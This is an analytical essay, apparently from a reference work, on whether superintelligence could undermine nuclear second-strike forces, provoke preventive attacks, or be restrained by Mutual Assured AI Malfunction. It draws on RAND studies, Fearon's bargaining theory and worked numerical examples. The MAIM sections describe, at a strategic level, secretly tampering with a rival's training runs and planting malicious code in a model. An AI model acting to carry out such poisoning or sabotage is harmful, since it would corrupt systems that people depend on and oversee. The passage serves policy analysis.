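A state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. In 2015 Russia revealed Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a huge warhead to an enemy's coast. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a response to Russian fears about American missile defences and first-strike weapons. Fearon suggests that a state facing perfect missile defences might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Ukraine smuggled in the drones it used to attack Russian airfields in 2025, although inspectors could detect nuclear material more easily than a drone.

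### Would a large lead be enough?

Sceptics mainly argue that all these tasks would have to succeed together. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. A superintelligence might report a 99.9% chance of success, but its estimate would rest on a model of the enemy's secrets and its own untested machines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because of such an estimate. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, partly for ethical and political reasons.

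Pimpale replies that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then build satellites, accurate missiles and interceptors faster than its rival could afford countermeasures. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or better robots, because he thinks most of the cost of aerospace products is intellectual labour.

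Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence. Research and development make up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. Making all of that free would cut total costs only two- or threefold. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs, which include materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale expects large savings there because the price of a part often reflects the engineering behind it. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 when its components may cost only a few thousand. That makes a tenfold fall possible for some products, but two companies' accounts are weak evidence for a whole arms industry. Design is also a smaller share of the cost when a country builds 100,000 copies of something.

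It is also unclear that a tenfold fall in the price of interceptors would be enough. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, which is a hundredfold drop. After a tenfold drop, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and decoys would give the missile's owner the advantage again. A superintelligence that ran automated factories might achieve the hundredfold drop.

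Much therefore depends on whether the leading state can build faster than the other can adapt. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years. Rivals would see thousands of satellites going up and could use those years to add submarines, scatter launchers or steal the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that an advanced AI might give its owner dominance over countries with much weaker systems but not over one that was only slightly behind. Some improvements would be harder to notice, though. For example, a superintelligence might find launchers by reanalysing data that a government already had, which wouldn't require building or launching anything. Winter-Levy accepts that such a breakthrough could create a dangerous period before the other side knew about it.

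Whether superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent probably depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States could probably not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could respond in kind. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its arsenal might protect it only for a time. Countries with small arsenals are the most exposed. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has an 82% chance of destroying all 20 in a small arsenal, but a much lower chance of destroying all 200 in a larger one. Sceptics have a strong case when both sides have advanced AI, but a weaker one when only the attacker has it and has years to use it.

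### Why fear is enough

Deterrence can break down even if a disarming strike would fail. Geist and Lohn concluded in 2018 that a tracking system would be destabilising if rivals merely believed that it worked. They looked ahead to 2040 but mostly set superintelligence aside, because they expected it to save or destroy humanity regardless of nuclear strategy. They suggested that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. One reason could be that a government that expects its weapons to become useless soon has an incentive to fire them while they still work, but would gain nothing by firing them afterwards.

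Suppose that in a crisis a government thinks its rival will attack with probability *a*. Being struck first would cost the government *B*, striking first would cost it *F*, and peace would cost it nothing. Striking first then looks like the lesser evil if

$$aB > F, \quad\text{or}\quad a > F/B$$

When both sides have secure forces, striking first hardly reduces the damage, so *F* is almost as large as *B* and only near-certainty of an attack would justify striking first. But if striking first would cut the loss by three-quarters, it is justified once a side thinks an attack is just over 25% likely. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Although Fearon is sceptical, he thinks this is a more likely danger than a planned strike.

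A state that seeks a first-strike capability may alarm its rivals even if it never intends to attack, because they cannot be sure of its intentions. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND's announcement of a study published that year, notes that governments may want such a capability only as leverage in negotiations.

Long before any crisis, states that fear a disarming strike have reasons to change how they keep their weapons:

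- **Larger arsenals.** More launchers mean more survivors, but the rival may answer with more weapons of its own.
- **Dispersed authority.** Letting junior commanders fire protects against an attack on the leadership. It also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war.
- **Launch on warning.** Firing before the enemy's warheads land saves the silos, but leaves only minutes to discover that an alarm is false.

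Each change makes a disarming strike harder but also makes an unintended war more likely. Even driving launchers faster raises the risk of road accidents with nuclear missiles. A frightened state might also attack its rival's AI programme before it produced anything decisive.

Horowitz (2026) also argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to put AI into their military systems in ways that speed up escalation. Quieter submarines and better-protected communications could therefore reduce the danger without threatening anyone. But as of September 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia were all trying to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons, while racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems. They have motives besides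 fear of AI, so the build-up is only weak evidence that AI is already undermining deterrence.

### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

A nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone, left the survivors permanently unable to rebuild, or gave some group lasting control over them. A war could kill hundreds of millions of people through blast, fire and radiation without doing any of these.

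Nuclear winter is the most discussed way a nuclear war could threaten people far from any explosion. If enough soot from burning cities rose above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out, it could dim sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Researchers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Their worst case assumed 150 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere.

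Researchers disagree mainly about whether so much soot would get there. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a long winter. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers objected that the simulated city had too little in it to burn. Nobody can settle the argument by experiment, and large forest fires are only a rough guide to burning cities. The number of deaths also depends on whether countries share food and switch to crops that tolerate cold.

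In climate models of nuclear winter, most of the soot falls out within about a decade, although Goldstein and Salib describe nuclear winter as irreversible. Even in Xia's worst case, roughly one billion of the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion would survive. That fits Ord's view that nobody has established how a war with existing arsenals would cause extinction. An unrecoverable collapse is harder to rule out, especially if a pandemic struck during the famine.

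Superintelligence could make the outcome worse by changing the weapons states have. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, compared with about 12,000 now, so arsenals could plausibly grow much larger again, and automated factories could make them larger still. States might also look for deterrents that no first strike could disarm. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions an engineered pathogen and a giant bomb salted with radioactive material, which a state could set off on its own territory. Either would threaten people everywhere, including in countries that had stayed out of the war.

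A successful disarming strike would burn fewer cities, but it could give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If the winner used that lead to impose a permanent tyranny, the strike would have caused an existential catastrophe with comparatively few deaths. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the death toll of such an attack from millions to tens of thousands, which would also make it easier for a leader to order one.

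## Would a state attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence first?

A government that expected its nuclear weapons to become useless once a rival had superintelligence could try to catch up, or it could attack before the rival finished building it. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that the attacker strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. It might be a war, a raid on data centres or a cyberattack. Unlike a first strike in a crisis, a preventive attack doesn't require any sign that the rival is about to fight.

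Historians have often attributed major wars to a state's desire to stop a rival from growing stronger. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that German leaders wanted war in 1914 to block Russia's rising power, though they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Not all historians accept this account of 1914, and a motive for war can exist for decades without causing one.

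### Why a promise would not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why reasonable governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that states bluff and hide their strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal suits both sides today, but one of them will have a reason to break it later and no higher authority can make it keep its word.

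A rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength if that prevented a war now. But its rival knows that the rising state can demand more once it is stronger, and so can't rely on the promise. This problem can arise even if neither state is greedy or mistaken. In Fearon's model, the two states agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly.

The weaker state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated the oil trade, it would have had great bargaining power over a country that depended on oil. Similarly, Chinese leaders might fear having to accept American terms on trade or Taiwan, even if they never expected an American invasion.

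*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. An intelligence explosion could cause an extreme shift of this kind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why promises about superintelligence would be especially hard to believe. First, a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial compared with what a government could gain from domination. For example, if AI made a country many times richer, it could easily afford to forfeit a sum that seems enormous now. Second, intentions can change, since the president who made the promise might leave office or lose interest in restraint once domination became easy. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

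A rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. Sharing an AI model would be easier than sharing a province, since the owner keeps its copy, but the United States would be giving China the technology it was racing to withhold. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. To prevent an attack, though, that help would have to arrive before the shift in power that the weaker state feared.

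### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so having the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The rival has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now and a 0.95 chance once it has superintelligence. The winner keeps the whole prize forever. The other state would suffer losses worth *c* in a war, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − *c*, or 5 − *c*, to it.

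If the weaker state waits, the best offer it can get this year is the entire prize, worth 1. It believes that there is then a probability *q* that its rival will acquire superintelligence. Fighting after that would be worth 0.5 − *c*, which is no better than nothing if *c* is at least 0.5, so the rival can take everything. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, the rival still has to leave the weaker state as well off as a war would, at 5 − *c*. For costs between 0.5 and 5, waiting is therefore worth

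$$1+0.9(1-q)(5-c)$$

and attacking pays if 5 − *c* is larger than this.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Attack pays if the believed chance of the shift (*q*) exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | never |

If war causes a loss of 1, a leader does better by attacking when the chance of the shift seems slightly higher than one in six. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, more than the 4 that the weaker state gets from war. The rival would like to offer that split but cannot guarantee that it will keep its word.

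When war costs 4 or more, enjoying the prize for a single year is at least as good as fighting, even if the weaker state is certain to lose everything afterwards. This looks reassuring for nuclear powers, because a nuclear war would cost more than almost any prize is worth. But the result assumes that the worst outcome of waiting is getting nothing. Suppose instead that a leader thinks domination by the rival would be worse than nothing, at −3. Waiting is then worth

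$$1+0.9\big[(1-q)(5-c)-3q\big]$$

and an attack that costs 4 pays if *q* exceeds one in four. How bad a leader expects defeat to be can therefore matter as much as how likely it seems. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for what such a leader fears, meaning that the United States would use superintelligence to end another country's survival as an independent state. They think that a government with this fear might accept a risk of nuclear war.

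### What leaders would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect international stability. They consider three ways that preventive pressures could lead to war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four main variables from a later version of the study:

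1. what kind of shift in power leaders expect;
2. how well the different preventive strategies would work;
3. how much those strategies would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including coercion once the rival is stronger.

The worked example includes the first and third variables directly. The fourth affects how bad defeat would be. If leaders expect a stronger rival to leave them alone, they have little reason to attack, however fast the rival is growing. This is why the United States did not consider attacking Japan or West Germany when their economies were catching up with its own.

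That later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the low overall estimate. Both versions also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows it works and may be able to use it to make an attack easier. A state trying to prevent the first AGI would have to act on a forecast, possibly against a stronger opponent. So winning the race would not necessarily end the danger of war, because the winner might become the attacker.

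The RAND study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think the first adopter will keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. But leaders would have to decide before they knew which would happen. Two presidents could read the same intelligence report and reach opposite conclusions because one thinks AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and the other expects an intelligence explosion next year. In the example with a war cost of 1, a president who puts *q* at 5% waits, while one who puts it at 30% attacks.

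Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack. But keeping leaders uninformed seems a poor solution. They would probably find out eventually, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and would then have less time to look for alternatives to force.

The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is less reassuring than RAND. It applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Patell and Guest note that published judgments differ dramatically, with Burdette and Demelash at the low end. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since a 1% chance of nuclear war is low in absolute terms but still a significant risk. Another part is about how leaders react to uncertainty. According to RAND's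 *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another study of preventive action, uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure to attack or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, rivals of the United States would also understand that an American project could give it this advantage over them, and they might attack to stop it.

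Public statements could add to their alarm. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

They describe three conditions under which the United States could race without a significant risk of war, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, but rivals could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking losing.

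An American lead would not last if China could steal the model. But if security were good enough to prevent theft, China might conclude that force was the only way left to stop the project. Tight security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, which would make the project easier to destroy in one attack.

Katzke and Futerman expect that an attacker would try to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, gambling that the United States would not respond with a full nuclear strike. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which players who had fallen behind regularly fought the leader. This is some evidence that people can decide to attack, but the players did not face the losses of a real war.

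The first of the three conditions is less contradictory than it sounds, because awareness is a matter of degree. In the worked example, a government that puts the chance of the shift at 30% would not attack if war cost 3, but it would have a strong reason to race. The United States and China could both take superintelligence seriously enough to compete for it, but not seriously enough to risk a nuclear war over it. It is contradictory, however, to argue that superintelligence would bring total dominance, that China knows this, and that China would still let the United States build it first.

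Katzke and Futerman also think the race is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. Their description implies that a state racing alone would get 2 and its rival 0, although their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps these two numbers. Using the payoffs implied by the description, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

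The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, which is how RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race. The main question is whether a government thinks winning would be valuable even after allowing for war, loss of control and upheaval at home. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

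### Two attempts to stop a bomb

The closest precedents concern nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. Military planners studied options including sabotage, a blockade and air strikes. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

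In 1964 a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an unprovoked attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it. China tested one a month later. American officials had been sure that China would get the bomb, so they had little doubt about *q*. They held back mainly because they had come to think the shift in power would be small, since the United States would still have vastly more weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to give its rival complete dominance would not have that reason to hold back.

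This was also an attempt to preserve an advantage, which RAND considers relatively more likely to lead to an attack. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States still chose not to attack.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little in response. It never rebuilt the reactor, but it started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium at other sites. Foreign inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

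Levy argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive response when they cross an important military threshold, and gives Israeli strikes at the nuclear threshold as an example. The strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor had an obvious deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material. AI progress may not offer such a clear moment to act, so a government could keep postponing a decision or fear that it had already waited too long.

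### Hard to see and easy to copy

Rendall and colleagues doubt that preventive war is likely for now, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. A data centre is not obviously a weapon, and it may also serve hospitals and banks.

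A commercial project could still alarm a foreign government, even if the company's own government had little to do with it. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman performance at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state, according to research quoted by Patell and Guest.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder for governments to count than missiles and aircraft. They and Katzke and Futerman, who think nobody could hide a superintelligence project, can both be right, because satellites can detect a huge data centre but not which program is running inside it. A rival might know that a project exists without knowing whether it is a month or a decade from success. Each side could then overestimate its own strength and go to war expecting to win.

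A false alarm could also start a war. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries first when they had the chance, according to an earlier RAND study of preventive strategy. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Iraq's nuclear programme was easier to misjudge from outside than a row of missile silos, and an AI programme would probably be even easier to misjudge.

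The speed of progress affects how much warning a rival gets. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, but it might not if an unexpected breakthrough caused a sudden jump. If progress took decades, China would have time to catch up and so have less reason to attack. A rival would probably be most tempted to attack at speeds in between, when it could see the lead growing but could not expect to close it.

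Even a government that wanted to attack might not be able to stop the programme. Software can be copied, so destroying a data centre might not destroy the AI running there. To include this in the worked example, suppose that winning the war ends the rival's programme for good with probability *r*, and that otherwise the rival rebuilds from its copies and takes everything. Ignoring whatever the attacker enjoys before then, fighting is worth 5*r* − *c*, where *c* is the attacker's losses from the war. If *c* is 1 and the shift is certain without an attack, attacking is worthwhile only if *r* is above 40%. If the shift has a 50% chance of happening, *r* has to be above 76%.

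An attack could still cause a long delay, because developing and running superintelligence would probably take enormous numbers of chips, which cannot be copied like files. A few months' delay might be enough for an attacker that was only slightly behind, though the rival would then have a grievance and perhaps a motive to strike back. Spreading the work among protected data centres with spare capacity would make both outcomes less likely, and Clark reports that RAND recommends this. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. However, distributed facilities might be harder for other countries to inspect.

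Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect restraint, and the precedents of China and Osirak offer little evidence of their effect because neither target could retaliate with one. Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to argue that a great power may still risk nuclear war if it fears that a rival is gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. The crisis did show that American leaders would run such a risk over Soviet missiles that had not been fired. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that many of his advisers wanted, and he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. That suggests leaders facing a dangerous shift in power would first look for an option short of a direct attack, such as the cyberattacks that Rendall and colleagues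 consider.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

A race to superintelligence could also lead to war over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. The main producer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes chips designed by other companies, including most of Nvidia's AI chips. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips. TSMC has since begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, so that figure is out of date, but the United States still depends heavily on Taiwan.

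China could therefore slow American AI without attacking American territory. A blockade of Taiwan could stop the chips from leaving, and an invasion would probably shut the factories. Either might seem less likely to provoke a nuclear response than bombing a data centre in Texas. Since 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China, so losing access to Taiwan's chips would reduce China's own AI computing power less than it would have without those limits.

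Attacking Taiwan would be a poor way for China to stop a project that is close to success. Chips that companies have already installed would keep working, and if an intelligence explosion came mainly from better software, the leading project might finish using computers it already had. Capturing TSMC's factories would not give China a working chip industry, because the factories depend on foreign machines, spare parts and materials, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to cooperate. China also buys many of the less advanced chips made in Taiwan, and a war would disrupt much of its trade.

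The AI race is probably more dangerous as an added strain on the dispute over Taiwan than as the sole reason for a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. If Chinese leaders already wanted to take the island, the chance to slow American AI could make them less patient. American leaders who thought Taiwan's chips would decide the race might be less willing to compromise. Building more chip factories in the United States would reduce the damage that losing Taiwan could do to American AI, but it would also weaken one American motive for defending the island.

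## Could threats of sabotage or mutual restraint keep the peace?

The threat of an attack might persuade a state to hold back its superintelligence project, so that its rivals would not have to carry the attack out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a way to use such threats. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, or mutual nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

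The saboteurs would begin quietly and do more only if that failed:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt the data centres' power or cooling.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
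5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay on the same idea, makes the weaker and more plausible claim that states "may soon enter" this situation. Today's projects may well be vulnerable, but that deters only leaders who expect an attack and change their plans to avoid one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr sees little sign of this. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

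Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the prediction into three steps and uses his own judgment to estimate the chance of each. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so by his estimates the chance of one is at least 42%. The 25% is the chance that sabotage causes the delay and the United States then backs down.

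### A line that both sides can see

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive. The threatening state has to tell its rival which action will trigger a response, and the rival has to believe the response will come.

A nuclear launch is an obvious trigger for retaliation, but AI improves in small steps, so a state could advance without ever doing enough at once to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states should draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. This is sensible, since automated research is the most likely source of a sudden large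 lead. But the line is still blurry, because companies can automate research one task at a time, as they have begun to do with coding agents.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. A state could also make its limits clearer over time, through talks or by starting with minor sabotage. But minor sabotage is a poor way to send a message, because if hackers secretly spoil a training run, the company may think its engineers made a mistake.

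### Telling a bid for dominance from ordinary work

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to watch but may be unreliable signs of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories, and the access they needed to monitor a project could let them steal it.

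False alarms would be a problem even for a good intelligence agency. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence. The agency raises an alarm in 90% of cases where this is true and 10% of cases where it is false. When it does raise an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%$$

Half of all attacks ordered on such alarms would hit a project that was not close to superintelligence. If the agency cut its false-alarm rate to 1%, 91% of attacks would hit a project that was close, but an agency that demands stronger evidence usually misses more real cases.

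States might not have time to gather stronger evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite David Abecassis's objection that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree on an earlier line with a wider safety margin.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller feared that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, because a frightened government could misread a rival's data centre with or without MAIM. But MAIM also encourages governments to prepare sabotage, and a leader can order a prepared attack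 more quickly on weak evidence.

### Sabotage without a war

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could sabotage today's leading projects. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat for companies to put them underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr disagree about physical attacks, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

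These claims are compatible if MAIM is meant only to delay dangerous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to do so for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. Sabotage could also make a project less useful without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to use the model for the military tasks that would give it strategic value.

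It is harder to judge whether the conflict would stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore hesitate to sabotage an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague lines can deter. If it protects the American power grid, it probably also partly protects the power plants and data centres that a saboteur would want to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't depend on retaliation, because sabotage stops the project directly. But the saboteur still has to consider whether its victim would retaliate.

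To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might also want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into their projects and disrupt them without missiles. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal a model, since it would be hard to design security that kept criminals out but let Chinese intelligence in.

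### Why stop if stopping costs as much as being stopped?

A threat to sabotage a project may be a weak deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a state that obeys the threat gives up its project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. It may therefore have little to lose by continuing and hoping to avoid the attack. If it finished the project first, it might also be able to prevent the attack.

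Suppose success is worth *V* to a state, rivals have a chance *d* of stopping the project in time, and a stopped project is worth nothing. Restraint is worth *R*. The threat deters if

$$R>(1-d)V$$

The threat of sabotage is much more effective when the rival also offers to slow its own project. If *R* is zero, as the objection assumes, the threat deters only when sabotage is certain to work. But if *V* is 10 and the offer raises *R* to 4, the threat deters whenever sabotage has more than a 60% chance of working.

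Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point when they describe deterrence as a path to cooperation. They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that raced anyway, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The last argument is weaker, since a state might protect its data centres only because other states were threatening to attack them.

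### Surviving the race instead

Two proposals by RAND researchers take the opposite approach to vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy aims to avoid strategic disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it.

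Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. It also includes better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and protection for power grids and other essential systems. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

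RAND's July 2026 work on resilience as a competitive advantage suggests that a country that lost the race to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it coped better with AI accidents and disruption. A government that believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second and less to gain from a preventive attack.

The two approaches give conflicting advice about data centres. Mazarr would disperse and harden them, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see drastic hardening as an escalation. Who is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would bring power. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with uneven progress across fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. In that case, hardening mostly removes the temptation to attack. But if a few months of automated research could produce an overwhelming lead, hardening would take away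 the rival's last means of preventing that lead, and the rival might attack before the hardening was finished. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion.

### When racing pays

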